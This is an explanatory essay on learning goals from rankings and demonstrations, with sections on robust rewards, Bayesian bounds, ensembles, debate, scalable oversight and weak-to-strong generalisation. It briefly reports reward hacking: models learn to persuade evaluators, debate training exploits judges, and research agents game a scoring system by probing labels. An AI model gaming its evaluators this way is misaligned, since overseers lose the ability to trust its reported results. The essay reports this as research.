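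Suppose we treat the gardener's last harvest, (3, 3), as the expert's and know that both crops are good. If the machine picks A = (5, 2), the opponent puts all the weight on mint and the machine loses 1. If it picks B = (2, 5), the opponent puts all the weight on tomatoes and the machine again loses 1. C gains 1 under any weights the opponent can choose, so v* is 1 and the machine picks C.

The algorithm finds such a policy in rounds, starting with equal weights on the features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

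Syed and Schapire tested it in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Machine that learned from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, trying to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Machine that learned from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
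| Machine with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Matching feature counts reproduced both experts' figures exactly. The game-based method did better, but the machine drove the same with the bad expert as with no expert, so its improvement in that case came from knowing which features were good. The fast expert limited the machine, which could not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because speed might have been all that mattered.

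When the observer does not know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its opposite. If every feature is paired with its opposite, v* is zero and the machine only mimics the expert.

A ranking can make up for some of the missing knowledge. The gardener's first three harvests show that w₁ + w₂ > 0, even if nobody knows the sign of either weight. The next table uses this condition and scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. It also gives the largest possible regret, since a machine could try to minimise that instead of comparing its result with the last harvest.

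| Choice | Smallest gain over (3, 3) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat (3, 3) | 0 | 2 |
| A = (5, 2) | −1.5 | 3 |
| B = (2, 5) | −1.5 | 3 |
| C = (4, 4) | just above 0 | 1.5 |

C is the best choice by either standard, but it is often not the best harvest. With true weights of (1, 3), for example, B is slightly better.

Mixing policies can help when no single option is safe. Suppose the fourth harvest, (4, 3), is in the record and ranks highest. A now has a kilo less mint than this harvest and C has a kilo more, and the gardener might object to either. But over ten years the machine could produce A four times and C six times, for an average of (4.4, 3.2). This differs from (4, 3) by (0.4, 0.2), which is 0.2 × (1, 1) plus 0.2 × (1, 0). The judge has approved both changes, so the average is better under every consistent goal, although some individual years may be worse.

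### How wrong the answer could be

A worst-case choice can still be a bad one, so it helps to know how bad. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines, for the observer's intended use, the loss that each answer x would cause if a reward function r were the true one. The observer gives the answer whose largest loss over the consistent set is smallest. The true loss cannot exceed that largest loss as long as the true reward is in the set. The paper calls this bound the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that use.

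Skalse and colleagues asked whether the remaining ambiguity could change the result at all. The certificate measures how much the ambiguity could change the result, so an observer can tolerate ambiguity that makes little difference.

The calculation is simple when the task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. If the difference in return can be anything from m to M, then

best estimate = (M + m)/2, largest error = (M − m)/2.

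On the climbing path, the gain from ending at 3 instead of 1 lies between 1/3 and 2, so the estimate is about 1.2, with an error of at most about 0.8. For ending at 10 instead of 3, the earlier range of about −9.3 to 7 gives an estimate of about −1.2, with an error of up to about 8.2. From the estimate alone, an observer might conclude that going on to 10 was slightly bad, but the certificate shows that the evidence hardly indicates whether it was good or bad.

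Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that computes an estimate and a bound on its error from comparisons and from demonstrations with a declared maximum shortfall. In their example, Alice values three kinds of item along a road, and an observer has six pieces of evidence about her preferences. The true difference in value between two routes was 0.39 in favour of the first. Rob-ReL calculated that the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 and estimated it at 0.2, with a certified error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have led to an error of 1.64.

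The actual error was only 0.19, but the observer could not have known that, and even the sign of the difference was uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the certificate by no more than a chosen margin. The proof requires some reward function that satisfies all the evidence with room to spare. Rob-ReL only compares two given policies, and finding the best policy by the same principle would need other algorithms. When the certificate is too large for the task, they say the observer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

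### Improvements under every consistent reward

Brian Ziebart's group at the University of Illinois Chicago looks for behaviour that is better under a family of rewards, without estimating any of them. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) aims for a policy that the demonstrator would accept. It trains the policy to reduce *subdominance*, which measures how far the policy's attempts are from being sure to satisfy the demonstrator by some margin.

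A policy can do well on average while dropping some kinds of good behaviour. If half the demonstrators take a short rough path and half a long smooth one, a machine might learn only the short one. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the whole spread of returns. They match the machine's attempts with the demonstrations using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch, and train on the pairs. They aim for the machine's returns to dominate the demonstrators' across a range of reward functions while preserving the different styles.

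*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rankings. Its method, SDPO, starts with an existing policy and several people's rankings of its outputs. A new policy *stochastically dominates* the old one for a person if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits that person's ranking. These functions can assign any numbers that preserve the ranking and need not be weighted sums of features.

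The machine may therefore shift probability from one output to another if every person ranks the second at least as high as the first. Suppose a policy makes the walker stop at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. One person ranks 3 above 2 above 1, and another ranks 2 above 3 above 1. The machine can shift probability from 1 to 2 or 3, but not between 2 and 3, because the two people rank them in opposite orders.

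In the experiment, a simulated robot moved from one corner of a square to the other. Two rankers preferred short routes, but only one wanted to avoid certain grey regions. The researchers compared SDPO with a policy trained on a weighted mixture of the rankers' true rewards and with SPO, a method that learns from preferences through self-play. The first three columns give improvement in standard deviations of the original policy's reward. For the last two, the researchers tried to pair each of 100 new attempts with a different old attempt that the ranker liked less.

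| Method | First ranker | Second ranker | Equal mixture of both | Successful pairs, first ranker | Successful pairs, second ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of true rewards | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 | 100% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 | 100% | 98.8% |

SDPO was the only method that improved results for both rankers. In exchange for its guarantee, it gave the first ranker only about a third of the improvement that SPO did, and it also did worse than SPO on the equal mixture. These results come from one small task with two rankers.

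Dominance also does little to help the machine go past the frontier. With one person's ranking of the walker's attempts, the machine can do no better than stop at 3 every time, which beats the old policy's average but not its best attempt. Nobody has ranked an attempt that ends at 4, so some reward function that fits the ranking gives it a lower reward than all three ranked attempts. Farajzadeh and colleagues' method can protect people with very different goals partly because it requires so little beyond what those people have already seen.

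### Giving each goal a probability

Worst-case methods ignore how likely each possible goal is. A Bayesian observer instead starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing the ranking, and multiplies it by how likely the ranking is under that function. Rescaling the results so they sum to one gives the *posterior*.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made Bayesian reward inference practical for video games with Bayesian REX. They first train a network to describe each screen with 64 numbers, using T-REX's loss and tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen. They then freeze the network and sample sets of weights for the 64 numbers, each approximately in proportion to its posterior probability. Drawing 100,000 samples takes about five minutes on an ordinary laptop.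 Older Bayesian methods had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each sample, which would take more than ten hours in these games.

Because the return is w·Φ, the observer can measure a policy's feature counts once and calculate its return under every sampled reward. The average of these returns is the predicted return. Their 5th percentile is a lower bound that the true return should exceed with 95 percent probability, if the prior and the model of the judge are right.

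In Beam Rider, the bound exposed a policy that looked excellent on average but did nothing. Brown and colleagues compared it with four partly trained policies. It survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game.

| Game and policy | Predicted return | 5 percent bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
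| Breakout, best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

Doing nothing in Beam Rider earned a predicted reward of about a thousandth of a point per step, which added up over a very long game. Under some of the sampled rewards, each step had a small negative value instead, which added up to a huge loss over the same number of steps.

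In Breakout, this caution would have led to a much worse choice. The last policy scored about 401, by far the best, but its bound was by far the lowest. Someone who chose by the bound would have picked a policy that scored about 41. Brown and colleagues suggest that the recorded attempts never reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking could not rule out a goal of hitting only the lower layers. When they added one attempt by the last policy at the top of the ranking and one by the do-nothing policy at the bottom, the bounds changed to 289.1 for the last policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy.

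Past the frontier, the prior has a large influence. Suppose the ranking on the climbing path only rules out values of 1/3 or more for the cost of effort c. One observer starts by treating all values of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another treats all orders of magnitude from 0.01 to 1 as equally likely, so c is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1.

| Prior | Probability that 10 beats 3 | Average gain from going to 10 | 5 percent bound on the gain |
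|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 43% | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 76% | 2.5 | −6.7 |

The observers have the same evidence and both priors seem reasonable, but a machine that maximises the average gain would stay at 3 under the first observer's prior and go to 10 under the second's. The cautious rule, which uses the lower bound, would keep the machine at 3 under both, so it is less sensitive to the prior here.

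In Bayesian REX, the 64 numbers act as part of the prior because the method can only consider goals defined in terms of them. How the observer uses the posterior also affects performance. In Enduro, a policy trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 487.7, while one trained on the most probable reward scored 135.0.

### Penalising poor coverage

An observer can also estimate one reward function and then mark down any option that depends on parts of it that the comparisons barely tested. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, call this *pessimism*. They measure how well the comparisons cover each direction with the matrix

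Σ = average of d·dᵀ,

where d is the difference in feature counts between the two options in a comparison. A direction in which the options often differed a lot has a large value in Σ. If x is the difference between a new option and some reference point, the option's score is

estimated gain − f · √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x).

The square root is large when x points in a direction along which the comparisons varied little. The number f sets the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse from becoming too large.

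For the gardener, both comparisons between neighbouring harvests have d = (1, 1). With (3, 3) as the reference point and λ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.98 for C and 6.7 for A. Suppose the observer again mistakes true weights of (1, 3) for (3, 1). The estimated gains are 5 for A and 4 for C, so without a penalty the machine chooses A. With f = 0.5, the scores become 1.6 for A and 3.5 for C, so it chooses C.

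More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the penalty on A. In the theory, f and the recommended λ both shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and in a direction the comparisons don't cover, the two effects cancel. The penalty goes away only if some comparisons trade tomatoes against mint.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss from this rule is at most roughly f times the square root calculated for the *best* option. If the comparisons cover the best option well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, and no method can improve on that rate in general. They also construct a problem with four options where the usual method, which acts on the most probable weights, has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks towards zero.

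The guarantee is weak when the best option lies in a direction that the record does not cover, which is often the case for a learner who has not got far. The guarantee also depends on the reference point. In an example from the paper, two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the first feature. Both options look very uncertain when measured from zero, but measuring from (1, 0) cancels the first feature and leaves only what the comparison covers. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data as the reference point.

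The formula does not apply directly to a neural network that learns its own features. Developers of language models often use a simpler form of pessimism, a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives a theoretical reason for this penalty, because answers the original model would give are more likely to resemble the answers in the comparisons.

### Asking several reward models

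Another way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several networks and see where they disagree. The machine can then maximise their average or lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such *ensembles* gave better results than single reward models, and that ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in later training. Neither kind stopped language models from exploiting errors that every member shared.

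A simple calculation shows why adding members has limited value. If n reward models make errors of the same typical size σ, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the error by 68 percent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only 26 percent, and even an unlimited number of models could not reduce it by more than 29 percent.

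Disagreement among ensemble members can also be a poor guide to errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Choosing new comparisons by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members' similarity, as all of them came from the same language model.

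*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on other models' judgments of its solutions instead of on correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several different evaluators than with one, but using several did not solve the problem. The model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The model had apparently found ways to persuade evaluators in general.

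An ensemble therefore protects the learner only where its members disagree about the goal. If they all assume that the trend of improvement continues in a straight line, even a learner that acts on their lowest score can overshoot the goal.

### The cost of protection

The gardener's example shows how protection limits improvement. In the table, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and the machine can choose A, B or C, or repeat the last harvest.

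| Goals the machine protects against | Best choice | Guaranteed gain over (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Only tomatoes matter | A | 2 |
| Both crops are good, and tomatoes have at least 70% of the weight | A | 1.1 |
| Both crops are good | C | 1 |
| Any goal that fits the ranking | C | just above 0 |
| Any goal at all | Repeat (3, 3) | 0 |

Adding goals can never raise the guaranteed gain, because each one gives the imaginary opponent another way to make the machine's choice turn out badly. The actual gain may be larger than the guarantee. For example, C gains 1 whenever both crops prove to be good, even if the machine was also protecting against a dislike of mint.

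The first three rows depend on knowledge that is not in the ranking. An observer who wants the machine to go well beyond the demonstrator has to rule out some goals that fit the ranking, for reasons outside it. How willing they should be to do this depends on what happens if they are wrong. Ignoring the possibility that only the lower bricks count in Breakout risks a wasted game, while ignoring the possibility that the feeding robot's spoon should stop at the mouth risks an injury.

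## Getting new evidence when people cannot judge the results

A machine that protects against every goal that fits the ranking gives up much of the improvement it could make, so it is often better to find out more about the goal first. A few well-chosen questions can reveal a lot about the goal while the learner or the judge can still tell which of two results is better, but once they can't, their answers may be no better than guesses.

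### Questions that divide the possible goals

A question is most useful when its answer depends on which of the remaining goals is correct. After the gardener's first three harvests, the observer knows only that w₁ + w₂ > 0. Asking whether (4, 4) is better than (3, 3) would reveal nothing, because it is better under every goal that fits the harvests. Asking whether A = (5, 2) is better than B = (2, 5) would show which crop is worth more per kilo, and so rule out half of the remaining directions. With two features and a judge who is always right, seven questions that each halve the possibilities leave less than 1 percent of all directions, compared with an average of 12.5 percent after seven random comparisons.

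On the climbing path, suppose all values of c below 1/3 are equally likely. The question that divides them evenly is whether position 8 is better than position 3, because the answer is yes only if c is below 1/6. The learner can't walk to position 8, but a judge may be able to answer from a description or a simulation.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, a method that invents attempts for this purpose. ReQueST first learns from random actions how the environment responds, which lets it simulate behaviour that nobody has tried. It then trains several reward networks and searches for four kinds of simulated attempt:

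- attempts on which the networks disagree most
- attempts with the highest predicted reward, which may expose errors that a machine would exploit
- attempts with the lowest predicted reward, which are often unsafe
- attempts unlike any that the user has labelled

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the networks learn from the labels, and the search starts again. Each search maximises

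J(attempt) + λ · log p(attempt),

where J measures how well the attempt fits one of the four descriptions and p is its probability under the simulation. A low λ allows strange attempts that could reveal a lot, and a high λ keeps them realistic.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal area in a square that also contained a trap. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test. Methods that used feedback only on places the agent had visited got no information about the trap. They wrongly rated continuing past the goal as good, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The agent trained with ReQueST never entered the trap. However, the user was a program with access to the true reward, and Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that questions about distant places would help. In a car-racing game, by contrast, realistic questions worked best.

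*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a simulated three-dimensional world. Training involved about a tenth as many unsafe acts as reinforcement learning typically does. The method still depends on people recognising unsafe or nearly unsafe states.

### Asking about what people neglected

An observer can also ask why a demonstrator seemed not to care about something. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop.

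Demonstrations alone cannot separate these explanations. In the paper's model, the probability of an attempt is proportional to

e^(a₁w₁Φ₁ + a₂w₂Φ₂ + …),

where aᵢ is the attention that the person pays to feature i. The data depend only on the product of attention and weight. A weight of 5 with attention of 0.1 predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 1 with attention of 0.5, and when attention is zero, any weight fits.

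The paper's method, ASQ, compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a robot either pursues or ignores that feature. It then lists the features the person seems to have neglected and prompts the person for new demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it assumes the person attended to those features in the new demonstrations and to the others in the original ones.

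In the study, 12 people guided a real robot arm under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale where the full range of rewards is 1.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
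| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that helped. Its advantage in reward was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not. Much of the gain came from the assumption about attention. Without it, demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, and when Merker and colleagues made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, and participants knew in advance that all four features mattered. The study therefore tested whether an explanation can direct people's attention, but not whether a robot can tell neglect from indifference.

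Different kinds of feedback can also fill each other's gaps. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, present LEOPARD, which learns from comparisons, good and bad demonstrations, and rankings of those demonstrations. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice of one attempt A over all the attempts ranked below it, with probability

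e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + sum of e^(βR(B)) for every B ranked below A),

where R is the learned return. With only one attempt below A, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

LEOPARD beat two existing ways of combining comparisons with good demonstrations on all four simulated tasks, but the best mix of feedback depended on the task. For HalfCheetah, 256 comparisons and four good demonstrations did better than 512 comparisons alone or eight good demonstrations alone. For the four-legged Ant and a lunar-landing game, good demonstrations alone did best. Programs with access to the true reward supplied all the feedback.

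LEOPARD also assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the machine does, now or later. If the observer enters a struggling learner's best attempt as a good demonstration, the method will treat any attempt that surpasses it as worse. Entering the learner's attempts only as a ranking would be safer.

### When the judge is guessing

A judge who cannot tell two results apart picks each one half the time, however often the observer asks. A judge with a misconception may do worse than chance, and then consulting more people can make the answer worse. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time when each person is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time when each is right 40 percent of the time.

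One way to avoid this is to move the frontier in small steps. If a judge can compare position 4 with position 3, the machine can move to 4, get a new ranking, and update its estimate of the goal before going on. When people can no longer rank the new attempts, a model trained on their earlier rankings can rank them instead, and its rankings can train the next model.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried such a chain on chess puzzles with language models from the GPT-4 family. A small model supplied moves to train a larger one, which did the same for a still larger one. The final model did better with two intermediate models than when the smallest model taught it directly. But the chain helped only a little on ordinary language tasks, and not at all when models had to learn which chatbot answers people preferred.

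Errors can also accumulate. Suppose each round turns the improvement direction by 5 degrees. After 18 rounds, the machine is moving 90 degrees away from the correct direction if every turn is the same way, and is typically about 21 degrees off if the turns are random. Small steps therefore give little protection against an error that every new judge inherits.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how well a chain would work if each model, once overseen, became the overseer of the next. At an Elo gap of 400, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to score about 91 percent of the points, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in a debating task and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in three others, which involved hidden roles, faulty code and wargames. The rates were lower with stronger systems.

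### Helping the judge

A person who couldn't find a flaw may recognise it when someone points it out. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several language models as judges. The statements they judged were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three short turns per copy. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

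| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement about four times in ten afterward. They also did better on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, though not by a statistically significant amount. The results for AI judges varied, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

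In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

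Decomposition also helps, by turning a hard question into easier ones. The method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) narrows a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. People can get simple checks wrong too, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these two errors together let a false claim past one check 15 percent of the time. The claim would get past three independent checks about 0.3 percent of the time, but if the person misunderstands what to look for, repeating the check may add nothing.

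The main danger is that training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe one experiment in which debate training improved models' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another experiment they describe, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight methods of this kind in production.

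The judge also learns more from these methods about a result than about the goal. A critic can point out that harvest A contains less mint than the last harvest, but the gardener still has to decide whether that matters. Decomposition can even hide the difficulty, because the gardener may be able to say whether 5 kilos of tomatoes and 2 kilos of mint are each enough without knowing how much mint a kilo of tomatoes is worth.

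### Students that surpass their supervisors

Burns and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weak supervisor's flawed labels. They hoped that the strong model would already understand the task, so the labels would only have to indicate which task the supervisor meant. If so, the student might follow the supervisor's intention without copying its mistakes. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation* and measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

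(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75, and the student would have scored 90 with correct labels, then the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. But students usually recovered only about 10 percent when learning which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like inferring a goal. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors.

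Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiments may be too easy, because the strong models had learned from text that contained plenty of human-level work. No such text exists for abilities that people lack.

Unfamiliar data make the problem harder. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on normal photographs and had them label corrupted ones to train a stronger student. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up worse than its supervisor. Attempts past the frontier are also unfamiliar to the judge, so a learner trained on its judgments could end up worse than the judge too.

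Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much to trust each supervisor. When the task was to learn preferences, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33 percent. It needs at least one supervisor that performs well on the new data, and unanimous labels can still be wrong if all the supervisors share a misconception. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the approach can also fail when incidental correlations affect both the weak supervisor and the data it labels.

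The largest improvement came from AI systems that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on chat preferences with two small Qwen models. The agents recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, whereas two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven days.

During their search, however, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the correct labels. An observer past the frontier would not have those labels. Some agents also exploited the scoring, for example by changing one answer at a time to work out the correct label. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise.

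### Teaching people to judge

An observer can try to raise the judge's limits instead of working around them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers wanted to find ideas in its network that people didn't know and teach them to grandmasters.

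They compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines that it had considered. If z is the network's internal activity at one point in a line, they looked for a direction v that satisfied

v·z(chosen line) ≥ v·z(worse line)

at every step. These conditions resemble the ones that a ranking puts on reward weights, and they also leave many possible answers. Schut and colleagues chose directions that used as few components as possible. They kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 percent of them. They then dropped those that human games could explain about as well as AlphaZero's games.

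Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

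Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts.

In this study, a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero's moves win games. With the gardener, agreement with the machine would be much weaker evidence, because a machine that wrongly inferred that the gardener wanted more mint could teach them to enjoy it. Their later judgments would then seem to show that the machine had been right.

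### Goals that a computer can check

Some goals can be tested without relying on anyone's judgment of the result. Scott Aaronson describes a recent example in his November 2026 post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, computing the permanent of a matrix takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. Both came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People can therefore know that the proof is correct even if they could never have found it or followed it.

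People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. That is usually far easier than checking the proof, and once they have done it, human ability no longer limits a machine's search for a proof.

Most human goals have no such test because nobody can write down exactly what would satisfy them. A program could weigh the gardener's tomatoes, but comparing harvests would require knowing how much the gardener values each crop, which is what the observer was trying to infer. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and the design of experiments as areas where it is hard for a program to verify results. Even in mathematics, a formal check covers only part of what people may want. If a student's proofs become more rigorous and easier to read, Lean can confirm that the latest one is valid, but it can't show whether the student would accept a less readable proof of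 a stronger theorem.

### Whether there is an answer to find

All these methods are meant to find out what the learner wants in situations the learner has never faced, but there may not always be a fact about this. The gardener may have no view about 50 kilos of mint until they have thought about it or tried living with it.

People often discover they were wrong about what was good for them, which is one reason to think there is a fact to be wrong about. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear liquids. Railton argues that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this true, whether or not he ever finds out. Similarly, the grandmasters wanted to win both before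 and after studying AlphaZero's moves, so the lessons could correct their judgment without changing their goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a fixed true reward, which reflects the same view.

The opposite case draws on experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but priced the second bet higher. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences in the course of answering, instead of recalling ones they already had. If so, asking about the gardener's mint may partly create the preference the observer hoped to find.

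Stuart Armstrong's work on value extrapolation starts from a similar difficulty. In *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), he describes human preferences as underdefined and often contradictory, so turning them into a single goal involves choices that the evidence does not determine. His later work asks how a value should carry over to a new situation where features that used to occur together no longer do. In the gardener's first three harvests, tomatoes and mint always rose together, so the gardener may never have needed to decide which mattered more.

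Both views can be right about different goals. Winning at chess has a fixed definition, and what will make a sick traveller feel better depends largely on facts about the body. Tastes and ambitions seem more likely to depend on what a person happens to learn. An observer could test this by teaching similar people the same things in different orders. Suppose some gardeners learn to make mint tea and then to bottle tomatoes, while others learn the same skills in reverse. If they all end up wanting the same harvest, their preference probably didn't depend on the order of the lessons. If each group prefers the crop it learned to use first, a machine that chooses the lessons also determines part of the goal, which is a good reason to let the gardener decide what to learn next.
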